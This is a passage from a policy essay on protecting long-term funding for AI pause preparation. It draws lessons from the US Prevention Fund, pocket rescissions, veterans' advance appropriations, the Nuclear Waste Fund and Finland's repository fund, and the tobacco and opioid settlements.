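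The fund became a target for cuts because it was permanent. When Congress raises mandatory spending or cuts taxes, its budget rules generally call for savings elsewhere, counted over ten years. Cutting a permanent fund of $2 billion a year can count as up to $20 billion in savings. Cancelling an annual programme's future budgets counts as none under these rules, because Congress hasn't voted for them yet. So legislators could pay for a popular benefit now by cutting prevention in years when most people would not notice.

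The Obama administration also used the fund for its own priorities, putting about $450 million, nearly half of the fund's 2013 money, into helping people enrol in the new health insurance markets. Congress later used the fund for vaccination and other programmes that had previously relied on annual appropriations. A permanent fund for AI preparation would be vulnerable to the same cuts and diversions. Its beneficiaries would be harder to identify than Medicare's doctors, and a legislator in 2030 would face very little political risk in cutting its funding for the years after 2035.

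### When the president withholds the money

A president can also refuse to spend money that Congress has approved, a practice known as impoundment. Under the 1974 act, a president who wants to cancel funding may withhold it for 45 days while Congress considers the request. If Congress hasn't approved the cancellation by then, the president must release the money.

In a pocket rescission, the president avoids that duty by sending the request with fewer than 45 days left in the fiscal year, so that the money expires before the waiting period ends. In August 2025 Trump did this with $4.9 billion of foreign aid, the first use of the tactic in nearly 50 years. A district judge ordered the government to spend the money, but the Supreme Court suspended that order on 26 September and let $4 billion lapse. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the court stressed this was not a final ruling. The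 majority thought the government had made a sufficient case, at that early stage, that the 1974 act barred the aid groups' lawsuit, and it gave weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs.

Trump used the tactic again on 25 September 2026, with five days left in the fiscal year. He targeted about $810 million, mostly for domestic programmes such as education, health research and immigration services. Four days later GAO, Congress's audit agency, told legislators that he could not lawfully hold the money until it expired (Freking, 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*). GAO objects that a president cannot cancel money alone by using a procedure for asking Congress to cancel it. The administration answers that the act allows a 45-day hold and doesn't forbid one that runs past the end of the fiscal year.

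Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026) describes lawsuits by a coalition of states, housing groups and recipients of education grants, who argue that the funding cancellations violate federal law and the Constitution. One judge temporarily stopped $56 million of housing money from expiring. In early October the cases were still unresolved, and the Supreme Court had never decided whether this way of cancelling funding is legal.

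The Supreme Court's 2025 order suggested that GAO might be the only body that can sue under the 1974 act. *Recent Developments on Impoundments, Apportionments, Grants*, by the budget blogger fedbudgetguy, collects press reports that GAO has only an acting head, who is wary of suing without Congress's approval, and that the White House has considered the deputy director of its own budget office for the permanent post. The Senate rejected a permanent ban on pocket rescissions in January 2026. The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (2026) reports that Republican leaders also refused to bar rescission requests in the last quarter of the fiscal year, although the senior Republican on the Senate's spending committee calls the tactic illegal.

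A pocket rescission works only on money with an expiry date, so it can't be used on no-year money, which never expires. No-year funding doesn't force a president to spend the money, though. In 2026 the White House budget office slowed the release of research money that Congress had already voted, and the administration has ignored GAO's findings that it withheld other funds illegally. But a court can still order the release of no-year money two years later. The money may be less useful by then because a research team may have broken up, but the government wouldn't need a new appropriation to start again.

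### Why veterans' health care held

Since fiscal year 2011, Congress has voted most of the money for veterans' health care one year ahead, under a law it passed in 2009. Veterans' organisations had campaigned for the change because late budgets repeatedly left hospitals unsure how much they could spend. The arrangement is still in place, and the budget has grown enormously.

Veterans are an unusually strong constituency. There are millions of them across the country, both parties court them, and politicians who close a veterans' hospital can expect complaints. Public broadcasting had its budget voted two years ahead, compared with one for veterans, and its stations reached 99 percent of the population, but it lost its money because one party had largely turned against it. Voting budgets ahead therefore can't explain why veterans kept their funding and CPB did not, since a hostile majority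 could have cancelled either.

The government shutdown of October 2013 is a better test of what advance funding contributed. Congress had failed to pass a budget, so much of the government had no permission to spend. Veterans' hospitals and clinics stayed open on money voted a year earlier. The offices that processed veterans' benefit claims depended on annual money, and the department sent home more than 7,000 of their staff. Both services had the same powerful constituency, but only the one with advance funding escaped disruption. Congress extended advance funding to disability compensation and pensions the following year.

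Advance funding therefore protected veterans' care from delay and deadlock, while its constituency protected it from deliberate cuts. A statute could also protect AI preparation from delay and deadlock. This would be worth having even without a constituency, because delay alone can seriously damage work that has to happen in sequence, such as testing inspection equipment before installing it.

### The argument against long funding

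An annual vote forces an agency to explain what it has achieved. If Congress votes ten years of money at once, the agency can continue a weak programme because the money is there, and its staff and contractors have a strong incentive to keep it going. Critics of public broadcasting argued that the internet had made it less essential and that its national programmes were politically biased. If they were right, advance funding had protected a programme that should have lost its money. Voters may also reasonably change their minds, including about AI.

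This objection is particularly strong for AI research because the subject changes quickly. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, so a ten-year research plan written that year might have committed most of its money to the wrong experiments. BioShield's planners had an easier task, since anthrax changed little between 2004 and 2013, but they still reserved too much for purchases and too little for development.

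One compromise is to appropriate money for a shorter term. The Congressional Research Service warned that a longer advance appropriation might make later transfers more likely, and suggested a term of more than one year but less than the four years then left in the programme's authorisation. A shorter term leaves less money idle and gives Congress regular chances to correct mistakes, but each new vote brings back some of the risk that funding won't be renewed.

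Congress can also fix a fund's total for several years without fixing its projects. Managers could then stop failing work and move its money to something better within the fund, but a minister could use the same flexibility to empty the fund. In 2013 Congress let the health secretary move up to $1.4 billion of BioShield's money to development over the next five years, enough to cover the whole 2014 appropriation. The secretary had to notify Congress of each transfer but did not need its approval.

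Individual contracts can provide some of the review that annual votes would otherwise supply. Officials were able to stop VaxGen's project without a vote in Congress because the company had missed a clear milestone and they were willing to enforce it. VaxGen kept about $2 million for security improvements that the government had required, and the rest of the $879 million remained available for other products.

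## The US Nuclear Waste Fund: money collected and not spent

BioShield, public broadcasting and the Prevention Fund depended on general taxes. The Nuclear Waste Fund looked safer because it had its own fee, contracts with the companies that paid the fee, and a legal deadline for waste disposal. Its balance had reached $51.4 billion by the end of September 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*, but the United States had not buried any of the reactor fuel the money was meant to dispose of.

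### The bargain of 1982

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. The usual plan is to bury it in a deep geological repository, a network of tunnels several hundred metres down in stable rock. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the federal government responsible for building one and made reactor owners pay for it. From 1983, owners owed a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity sold, so the owner of a large reactor paid $8 million a year on sales of 8 billion kilowatt-hours. In return, the Energy Department signed contracts promising to start taking their spent fuel by 31 January 1998.

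The owners also owed a one-off fee for fuel they had used before April 1983. They could postpone this payment until the Department of Energy collected the waste, and some did. The department's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025* puts their debt at about $2.8 billion including interest, almost half of it in Illinois. These companies kept their cash while the department failed to collect the waste, a protection that owners who paid promptly did not have.

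The fees went into a separate Treasury account. The 1982 act listed the permitted uses of the money but left it to Congress to release some each year, as Bearden (2015) explains in *Nuclear Waste Fund*, testimony for the Congressional Research Service.

### Why the work went short

The fees and the spending were in different parts of the federal budget. Congress counted the fees as negative mandatory spending, so they reduced the total for that part of the budget. Money for the repository came from annual appropriations, which usually had to fit under a cap that the fees did not raise.

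Suppose the fees bring in $750 million and the department asks for $500 million. If Congress grants the full amount, it has $500 million less under the cap for everything else, such as dams and laboratories. If it grants only $200 million, it can give the other $300 million to those projects. Reactor owners pay $750 million either way, which reduces the reported deficit by that amount. Legislators can therefore cut the repository's budget to fund other projects without losing any of the fees.

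Each fee also reduces the deficit only once, in the year it is paid. If Congress votes $2 billion in 2030 to dig tunnels, the full amount counts as new spending, however much the fund holds. Like most federal trust funds, it holds almost nothing but Treasury bonds, and even the interest is a transfer from one federal account to another.

The Congressional Budget Office gave Congress the totals in *The Federal Government's Responsibilities and Liabilities Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act* (Cawley, 2015). The table compares them with the department's most recent full-year figures.

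| | 1983 to September 2015 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Received from reactor owners | $21.6 billion | $8 million |
| Interest credited | $20.3 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Spent on the programme | $7.6 billion | $22 million, partly from other accounts |
| Balance at the end | $34.3 billion | $51.4 billion |

While the fee was in force, it raised about $750 million a year. The whole programme, including a contribution from general taxes for military waste, received $577 million for 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). Congress cut this to $500 million for 2006 and $444.5 million for 2007. The department needed more money in these years because it was preparing a 10,000-page application for a licence to build the repository. In 2002 it had expected to submit the application in fiscal year 2004, but it did not do so until June 2008. The delay was due partly to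 tight budgets and partly to a federal court's 2004 decision to throw out part of the radiation standard for the site.

A different accounting rule could have removed much of the conflict. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, also charges the industry fees. These fees depend on how much Congress appropriates for the commission, and they offset that appropriation. If Congress votes the commission another $10 million that the industry must cover, the fees rise by the same amount, so the money doesn't have to come from another programme. Cutting the commission's budget would save the industry money but give Congress little extra to spend elsewhere. A levy on AI companies could work the same way, although the companies would then have a reason to lobby for a smaller safety budget.

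### The end of Yucca Mountain and of the fee

The 1982 act required a scientific comparison of possible sites. In 1987 Congress ended the comparison and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert. Nevada has no nuclear power plants and did not want other states' waste. It formally objected in 2002, but Congress overrode the objection, with the House voting 306 to 117 (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

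Senator Harry Reid of Nevada became majority leader in 2007, and Barack Obama promised during his presidential campaign to stop the project. In July 2009 the Department of Energy (2009) told Congress that it had eliminated all funding for developing the site. The department asked to withdraw its licence application in March 2010. A licensing board refused, but Congress provided no more money to build the repository. A court later ordered the regulator to resume its review with leftover funds. The regulator's staff concluded in January 2015 that the design met most of the safety requirements, but the finding had no effect because the project had already ended.

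Reactor owners were still paying $750 million a year. The law required the energy secretary to check each year whether the fee was too high or too low. The owners and state utility regulators sued because the Energy Department could no longer explain what the fee was for. In June 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington ordered the department to do a proper assessment. The department replied that it couldn't tell whether the fee was adequate, because the fund might end up anywhere between a $2 trillion deficit and a $4.9 trillion surplus.

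In *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy* (2013), the D.C. Circuit called this range "absolutely useless". It also rejected the department's new strategy, which assumed that the repository would be somewhere other than Yucca Mountain, the only site the law allowed. The judges ordered the secretary to propose a fee of zero but did not order a refund. The department stopped charging the fee in May 2014. Payments can resume once the department has a lawful plan whose cost it can estimate.

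An AI levy written the same way could face a similar lawsuit. If a later government abandoned the inspection system the levy was meant to fund, companies could reasonably argue that nobody could calculate what they owed. This rule protects companies from paying indefinitely for nothing and gives a government that wants the revenue a reason to keep a credible plan. But a government willing to give up the revenue can end both the work and its funding.

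The fund has grown since 2014 on interest alone. In 2025 the interest was nearly 90 times what the department spent. The remaining tasks in its budget request (Department of Energy, 2025) include managing the fund's investments, administering the contracts with reactor owners and guarding the empty site at Yucca Mountain.

### Paying for the missed deadline

The department had no repository in January 1998 and has not collected any fuel under the contracts since. Its customers had to build storage at their own plants, and they sued for the cost. The Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) states that by 30 September 2025 the government had paid $12.2 billion in settlements and court awards and expected to pay another $38.6 billion to $44.3 billion. The likely total is about as large as the balance of the waste fund.

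The government pays these damages from the Judgment Fund, not the waste fund. The Judgment Fund is a permanent appropriation for court awards against the government, and it pays whatever is due without a new vote in Congress. Under these budget rules, the repository had to compete with other programmes for money every year, but no appropriations committee had to give up anything to pay for the delay. If the committee that cut the repository's budget had also had to find the money for the damages, it would have had a strong reason to get the repository built.

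The arrangement has not saved the government money overall. Cawley calculated that by 2015 it had reduced federal deficits by $5 billion, counting the fees, the spending on civilian and military waste, and the damages. But the same calculation with the department's 2025 figures gives a net cost of about $2 billion. The government still has to dispose of the waste, which the department estimated in 2008 would cost $96 billion in 2007 prices, over more than a century.

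The damages show that a contract can protect people who pay into a fund without ensuring that the work gets done. An AI company that had paid for an inspection system might win compensation if the government never built it, but the public would still have no inspection system.

### Finland's fund and repository

Finland also makes reactor owners pay for disposal, but it left them responsible for doing the work. Teollisuuden Voima (TVO) and Fortum own Posiva, which built the country's repository on the island of Olkiluoto. The owners must ensure that Posiva has enough money, as Demokraatti reports in *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026).

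Under the Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, the companies pay into the State Nuclear Waste Management Fund, which is outside the state budget. The government estimates the cost of dealing with all existing waste and dismantling the reactors, and uses this estimate to set a target for each company's share of the fund. A company below its target pays in the difference, and a company above it gets money back. The companies must also give the state guarantees for any costs that their payments don't yet cover.

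The fund does not normally pay for construction. Suppose a company has €1 billion in the fund, enough to cover all its remaining costs, and spends €100 million of its own money on tunnels. If the remaining costs fall to €900 million, the fund returns €100 million. The company recovers its money by finishing part of the job, and if it delays, the money stays in the fund. American reactor owners paid the same fee per kilowatt-hour whether or not anyone made progress.

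The 1987 act also let contributors borrow back up to 75 percent of their share, with interest and against security, and let the state borrow from the rest. This made the charge easier for companies to bear, but the Finnish fund, like the American one, might then hold mostly promises to repay. The Finnish fund can, however, demand repayment or claim the security without a vote in parliament, while the US Energy Department cannot cash its bonds for the repository until Congress appropriates the money.

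AI companies would be riskier borrowers than utilities. A utility can keep selling electricity while it pays for disposal, but an AI company might lose much of its income during a long pause. Many AI companies could fail at the same time, just when the fund needed its money back. The loans would need collateral that kept its value in a pause, so AI chips or shares in AI companies would be a poor choice.

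The refunds also depend on an estimate of the remaining costs that both sides can accept. Engineers can price tunnels and copper canisters but not the remaining alignment research, so refunds would suit better-defined tasks, such as securing a data centre or installing monitoring equipment.

Finland granted Posiva an operating licence on 22 October 2026, the first in the world for a spent fuel repository. eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) reports that construction began 22 years earlier. The licence runs to the end of 2070 and covers up to 6,500 tonnes of fuel. Disposal has not started. Posiva must first complete its tests and pass another inspection by the Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, and Posiva has given no detailed schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026).

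Even Finland has missed its government's 1983 target of beginning disposal around 2020. The ministry first asked the nuclear regulator, STUK, for an opinion on the licence by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline in stages to June 2026. STUK gave its approval in August 2026. By then, it and its outside experts had worked more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026).

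### How much the fund's design explains

Finland's method of choosing a site probably mattered more than its fund. A Finnish municipality can veto a repository. Eurajoki, which includes Olkiluoto, already had two reactors, and its council voted 20 to 7 in favour in January 2000. The national parliament approved the project the following year by 159 votes to 3. Nevada had no comparable veto, and it spent decades fighting the Yucca Mountain repository through courts, regulators and elections.

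The United States has also opened a repository on annual appropriations, so funding one this way is not impossible. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, in a salt bed in New Mexico, has taken waste from nuclear weapons production since 1999. Leaders in the nearby town of Carlsbad wanted the project and the jobs. The comparison is imperfect because the plant's waste is easier to handle than spent reactor fuel.

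Ring-fencing the money is not enough either. In 2017 Germany's reactor owners paid about €24 billion into a fund outside the federal budget, but the country still has no disposal site for its spent fuel.

Scale made the American task harder too. Finland has five reactors at two plants. The United States has over 99,000 tons of spent fuel at 75 sites in 33 states, according to Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026). That is about 15 times what Finland's repository can hold, and it already exceeds the legal limit for Yucca Mountain, so Congress would have to change the law even if it revived the project. A larger programme also gives more states a reason to object, because waste has to cross them to reach the site.

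Better access to the money would probably have brought the licence application forward by some years. That might have mattered a great deal, because if the regulator had approved construction before 2009, Obama would have had to stop a licensed project with contractors on site, though he could still have done so. Even an automatic right to spend the fund would not have required an energy secretary to pursue a licence. The fund's design can explain much of the slow progress before 2009, but politics and the lack of local consent explain most of what happened afterwards.

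Finland's decision to leave the work with the companies may have mattered more than keeping their money outside the budget. Posiva's owners had to pay for disposal whatever happened, and they wanted to keep running reactors. American reactor owners had handed the task to a federal department whose leaders could abandon it without losing their own money.

Preparing for an AI pause could run into a problem similar to siting. Inspectors need access to data centres, and the governments and companies that own them may refuse. A well-protected fund could then pay for equipment that nobody would install, so negotiators would need to secure consent to inspections before spending heavily on inspection equipment.

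### Proposals to repair the fund

In 2006 the Bush administration proposed a bill to change budget procedures so that Congress could increase the programme's funding more easily. The bill would also have removed the limit on waste at Yucca Mountain and let the government override local transport rules (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Congress did not pass it, and a second attempt in March 2007 also failed. Combining the budget change with the power to override local rules gave Nevada's allies more reasons to oppose the bill.

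After Obama stopped the project, the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future, which he had set up, recommended moving the work from the Energy Department to a new organisation with no other responsibilities. It also proposed that reactor owners send the government only as much of each year's fee as Congress appropriated, and put the rest in trust accounts at outside institutions. Congress could then no longer use unspent fees to make the deficit look smaller. The commission also wanted the new organisation to have access to the old balance without depending on annual appropriations.

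The budget rules make each of these changes look expensive. In 2015 the Congressional Budget Office still included $385 million a year of possible future fees in its forecasts, about half the old amount, because the department might restore the charge. A law that sent that money to outside accounts would remove $3.85 billion of expected receipts over ten years, and Congress would probably have to find matching savings. Releasing the old balance would cost far more, since the government has already spent the cash. That cost is real, but the cost of redirecting future fees mostly reflects Congress's earlier reliance on money it owed to the repository.

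The usual argument for annual votes applies here too, because an organisation with $51 billion in hand could spend years on a bad site or an overpriced design. Congress could limit this risk by releasing the money in stages, for example once when the regulator approved a site and again when it approved construction. However, each stage would give opponents another chance to block the work.

Most of the experts GAO consulted wanted Congress to restructure the fund and adopt a consent-based siting process. The two changes depend on each other because a community has more reason to agree to a repository if it trusts that the promised money will arrive, and secure funding is of limited use without a site.

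The Trump administration is now trying a broader offer of "innovation campuses" that would combine waste management with other nuclear work, and in July 2026 it named five states as candidates for storing waste (Patteson, 2026, *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*). The plan needs support from Congress, according to *Congress welcomes Trump's nuclear waste plan* (Acharya, 2026). Under the 1982 act, as the appeals court read it in 2013, the department may not consider any permanent site except Yucca Mountain, and it may not build temporary storage until the regulator has licensed a permanent repository. Congress added the second rule to stop temporary storage from becoming an excuse for never building the repository, but with Yucca Mountain abandoned, the rule now blocks temporary storage as well.

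## Tobacco and opioid settlements: industry money diverted to other uses

American states spent most of the money from the 1998 tobacco settlement on purposes unrelated to tobacco. Unlike the Nuclear Waste Fund, most of which sat unspent, the companies' payments were available to the states as soon as they arrived. When states and cities sued the opioid industry two decades later, their negotiators tried to prevent settlement money from being diverted again.

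### What the tobacco companies agreed to pay

In the 1990s the states sued tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating smoking-related illness. In November 1998 the four largest companies settled with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas had already settled separately. According to *The Master Settlement Agreement*, by the National Association of Attorneys General, more than 45 companies eventually joined, and they keep paying for as long as they sell cigarettes in the United States.

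R.J. Reynolds' copy of the *Master Settlement Agreement* (2024) sets base payments that rise from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion a year from 2018. The actual payments increase with inflation and decrease when the companies sell fewer cigarettes. *The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement*, from the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, puts total base payments through 2025 at more than $204 billion.

The tobacco settlement's preamble mentions "significant funding for the advancement of public health", but GAO told Congress that states may use their payments for any purpose. In fiscal year 2004, states used about 44 percent of the payments to cover budget shortfalls. From 2000 to 2005, they put 30 percent toward health care and 22.9 percent, or about $12.8 billion, toward budget shortfalls, according to GAO's *Tobacco Settlement*.

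In fiscal year 2026 the states will collect $21.7 billion from the tobacco settlement and tobacco taxes, and spend $728.6 million, or 3.4 percent, on preventing tobacco use and helping people quit. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children* compares this with the $3.3 billion that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends. Only Maine meets its recommended level. The 3.4 percent figure is a little unfair to the states, because two-thirds of the revenue comes from their own tobacco taxes. The settlement brings in about $7 billion, according to the campaign's chart *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue*, and prevention spending equals about 10 percent of that.

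The tobacco settlement probably started some new prevention work. Only three states spent anything on prevention before 1999, and by 2002 the states together were spending $749.7 million, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending*. But they are spending less than that in 2026, even before adjusting for inflation.

### The clause that protected the companies

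The settling companies worried that rivals that made no payments would undercut them, so they negotiated a cut in their payments if they lost market share. The first two percentage points of lost share don't count, and each further point reduces the payments by 3 percent, with a different rate for very large losses. If the companies had 99 percent of the market in 1997 and later had 92 percent, the cut would be 15 percent, provided a firm of economists found that the settlement had contributed significantly to the loss.

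A state can avoid the cut by passing and diligently enforcing a law that removes the rivals' cost advantage. States without such a law absorb that state's share of the cut, and could in principle lose their whole payment. Minutes from the North Dakota Legislature (1999) show that the state's attorney general, Heidi Heitkamp, testified for a bill of this kind on 13 January 1999, seven weeks after the settlement.

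These laws also made the rivals' cigarettes more expensive, which is good for health. But a state could lose a great deal of money for neglecting the companies' market share, and the negotiators set no penalty for spending nothing on prevention, though they knew how to write a condition that legislatures would take seriously. An AI levy shared among several governments could use the same method, so that any government that failed to fund its agreed safety work would lose part of its share to the others.

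### Selling future payments for cash

A state that did not want to wait for its money could sell the right to future payments, a practice called securitisation. In 2002 Washington State sold 29.2 percent of the payments due from July 2003 onwards to a public body, the Tobacco Settlement Authority. The authority paid for them by selling bonds to investors, which would be repaid from the tobacco companies' payments.

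Suppose a state sells its share of future settlement payments, worth $40 million a year for 25 years, or $1 billion in all. Investors who want a 6 percent return would pay about $510 million today, but only about $400 million if they expect falling cigarette sales to shrink the payments by 3 percent a year. The state therefore raises over $100 million more if investors believe that people will keep smoking.

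States already had an interest in cigarette sales because their yearly payments depended on them. That interest was more immediate for a state planning to sell some of its future payments to investors, since a successful campaign against smoking could lower the price. After the sale, the investors carried much of the risk on the payments they had bought. Washington still depended on cigarette sales for the 70.8 percent of payments it had kept, and any state that hoped to sell more bonds later had reason to want the first ones repaid.

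Securitisation also limited later legislatures' ability to spend more on prevention, because part of the settlement money was already committed to bondholders. According to GAO, twelve states raised $10.6 billion by selling future payments in fiscal years 2002 and 2003, and used 66 percent of the 2003 proceeds to cover budget shortfalls. GAO also reported that repaying the bonds took 24 percent of all the settlement money states allocated in fiscal year 2005, and that states expected it to take 29 percent in 2006.

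A government could just as easily sell the future revenue from a permanent levy for AI safety research. The law creating the levy would need to forbid borrowing against that revenue, or the government could spend 20 years of research money in the first recession.

### The foundation that legislatures couldn't reach

The same settlement created a charity, the American Legacy Foundation, now called Truth Initiative. The companies agreed to pay it $25 million a year for ten years, plus $1.45 billion between 1999 and 2003 for public education. This money went to the foundation through an escrow agent, so no legislature had to appropriate it. Associations of attorneys general, governors and state legislators each chose two of the eleven directors, and those six chose the other five.

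In 2000 the foundation launched "truth", a national advertising campaign aimed at 12- to 17-year-olds. In one commercial, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent a day's deaths from smoking.

The main study of the campaign's effect, published in 2005 by Matthew Farrelly and colleagues, compared smoking among school students across the country's 210 television markets, some of which received more of the advertising than others. It used yearly surveys of about 50,000 students from 1997 to 2002 and adjusted for family background, cigarette prices and state spending on tobacco control. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's review of prevention programmes, summarises the results. Students in markets with more advertising were less likely to smoke. Youth smoking fell by 7.3 percentage points between 1999 and 2002, to 18.0 percent, and the researchers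 estimated that it would have fallen only to 19.6 percent without the campaign. By that estimate, the campaign accounted for about 22 percent of the decline, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers.

Nobody had assigned the advertising to markets at random, so local laws or school programmes could explain part of the difference. The surveys also sampled different students each year instead of following individuals. A 2009 study by Farrelly and others partly fixed this by tracking 8,904 adolescents. It linked every 100 advertisements seen by the average young person (10,000 rating points) with a 20 percent lower risk of starting to smoke. However, *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* found no evidence that seeing the televised campaign in the last year of school affected whether people started smoking at 19 or 20. The campaign probably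 prevented a good deal of teenage smoking, but the exact amount is uncertain and the effect may not have lasted into adulthood.

Florida's state-run "truth" campaign, the model for the national one, is a rough comparison because it depended on the state budget. Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010), in *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*, surveyed about 1,800 young people at a time, during the campaign and after it ended. Smoking was still falling in 2004, but by 2006 it had risen significantly among those aged 16 and over. The study had no comparison state, so it can't show that the end of the campaign caused the rise.

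The foundation's funding bypassed legislatures but was not permanent. After 2003 the companies owed another $300 million a year for public education only if they held at least 99.05 percent of the cigarette market. Their share fell below that level, and the foundation continued on its savings. The settlement also barred it from lobbying and from using the education money for the "vilification" of any company. An independent AI safety institute funded through a deal with the AI industry might face similar terms, since the companies would help write them.

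### Stricter rules for the opioid money

Companies that made, distributed or sold prescription opioids are paying roughly $58 billion to settle lawsuits over the addiction crisis. Three drug distributors agreed in 2021 to pay up to about $19.5 billion of this over 18 years, according to AmerisourceBergen's *Distributors Approve Opioid Settlement Agreement*.

National Opioid Settlement's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal of Settling Distributors with Prejudice* (2022) requires at least 85 percent of the distributors' money to go to opioid remediation, which means treating and preventing addiction and dealing with other harm from the epidemic. State spending plans must reserve at least 70 percent for future remediation. Other settlements are stricter. The minimum for the pharmacy chain CVS is 95.5 percent, and the rest may pay only for certain lawyers' fees, according to Michigan Association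 of Counties' *National Opioid Settlements Spending and Reporting Requirements* (2025).

These rules are a large improvement on the tobacco settlement, but they are hard to enforce. The 85 percent requirement applies to the whole 18 years and expressly not to any single year, so falling short in one year is not in itself a breach. Governments have to report only the money they spend on something other than remediation, so a town that buys police equipment and calls it remediation has nothing to report. The definition of remediation also includes reimbursing governments for past programmes, except with the money reserved for future remediation.

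### What investigators found in 2025 and 2026

Most of the opioid money that reporters could trace has gone to relevant work. *Sock Hops and Concerts*, a 2025 investigation by KFF Health News with Johns Hopkins University and the nonprofit Shatterproof, found that governments spent or committed nearly $2.7 billion in 2024, including about $615 million for treatment, $279 million for overdose-reversal drugs and training, and $227 million for housing. More than $61 million went to law enforcement. The investigators could not trace about 20 percent of the money through public records, so more may have gone to other uses than they found.

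Some of the disputed spending was arguably remediation. Irvington, New Jersey, spent more than $600,000 of settlement money on concerts, which the state's acting comptroller called a waste and a misuse. The township replied that the concerts reduced stigma and that at least four people sought treatment there.

Substitution, where settlement money replaces existing funding, involves larger sums and is harder to see. Washington, D.C. planned to use about $2.3 million of settlement money in fiscal year 2027 for its share of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. At least another $5.5 million would go to treatment centres that the general budget had supported. KFF Health News' *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation’s Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money* (2026) explains that this would keep total spending on treatment flat, although a D.C. law requires that the money "shall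 supplement, and not supplant" other funds.

New York's advisory board feared the same on a larger scale, warning that the state could use the money to replace lost federal funding (Zou, 2025, *Opioid Settlement Advisors Say Hochul Administration is Keeping Them in the Dark*). These cases can't show how much displacement is typical. Economists have tried to estimate that from school lotteries and other earmarked taxes.

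Unspent settlement money can also be diverted. Nassau County, New York, moved nearly $14 million of interest on its opioid money into its general fund, then returned it after a public outcry. In New Jersey, at least 25 towns allocated about $2.3 million to improper uses such as monogrammed jackets and police vehicles, according to a digest by the Partnership to End Addiction. More than $53 million sat unused in municipal accounts. Waiting is probably sensible for a town without a good plan, but it also means that people who need treatment now are not getting it.

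### Rules without an enforcer

KFF Health News' *Leadership Vacuum* (2026) describes how three New York state offices that could plausibly police the spending deferred to one another. The addiction agency can withhold future funds from local governments that break certain rules, but it had never done so. In 2025 its commissioner said the agency had no oversight of the money that goes directly to counties and cities. The attorney general's office pointed to its state and local partners. The comptroller began an audit in February 2026.

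The companies receive the reports on non-remediation spending but have little reason to object, because they owe the same amount however governments use the money. People with addictions and their families have a reason to object, but they mostly have to rely on publicity. Under the tobacco market-share clause, by contrast, the companies that benefited from the rule also gained money when a state broke it.

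The attorneys general of Michigan and Kansas have published lists of things that opioid settlement money may not buy. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, has proposed independent audits of anyone who receives more than $1 million, though no state had adopted the proposal by July 2026. These audits would reveal invented programmes and missing money, but they would show whether settlement money had replaced existing funding only if the auditor also had to compare the general budget with earlier years.

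For AI preparation, the safest arrangement would probably combine an independent recipient like the tobacco foundation with a narrow purpose clause and a named enforcer. The clause should be narrow because a broad term such as "AI safety" would let a ministry charge its ordinary computer security budget to the fund. The enforcer should be able to stop payments, and a research institute or another government that loses money through a breach should be able to sue.

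### The case for letting legislatures choose

States can reasonably defend how they spent the tobacco money. They had sued to recover health costs that taxpayers already paid, so the payments could be seen as a refund to the general budget. Some states told GAO that health costs had kept them from funding other needs, and that the settlement gave them a chance to catch up. Elected legislators can weigh prevention against schools and hospitals, and voters can remove them. Attorneys general who negotiate with companies in private are arguably the wrong people to set budgets decades ahead.

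The opioid settlement negotiators accepted part of this argument. NAAG's *Executive Summary of National Opioid Settlement* (2022) explains that the list of approved uses is broad so that governments "can decide what will best serve their communities". Washington's health department similarly defends its plan by noting that the elected council approved the budget. That defence is weaker because the rule against substitution was also the city's own law, which the council could have amended openly if it wanted to use the money for existing costs.

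Tobacco states can also cite declines in smoking. According to NAAG, cigarette consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019, and regular smoking among high school students dropped from 36.4 percent in 1997 to 6.0 percent in 2019. The settlement contributed by raising prices and restricting advertising, even where states spent little on prevention. A levy on AI companies might slow them down, but it would have no comparable effect on preparation. Somebody would still have to do the research and build the inspection system, and a government that spent the levy on schools would be no closer to meeting the pause's exit condition.

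## Does earmarked revenue raise spending? Evidence from school lotteries and other taxes

Economic theory predicts that an earmark will often leave spending on its purpose unchanged, because money is fungible. This prediction applies whenever the legislature already planned to spend more on the purpose than the earmark brings in, because it can then withdraw the same amount of general money.

Displacement can also be partial. In the same example, a government spends $300 million a year on AI safety research and gains a $200 million levy. If the finance ministry cuts general funding by only $140 million, total spending rises by $60 million, or 30 cents for each earmarked dollar.

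Even those 30 cents aren't all due to the earmark. The government would have spent some of the $200 million in new revenue on research even without restrictions. If it would have spent $20 million, the earmark added only $40 million, or 20 cents per dollar. Some studies estimate the total effect and others the effect of the earmark alone, which makes their results look further apart than they are.

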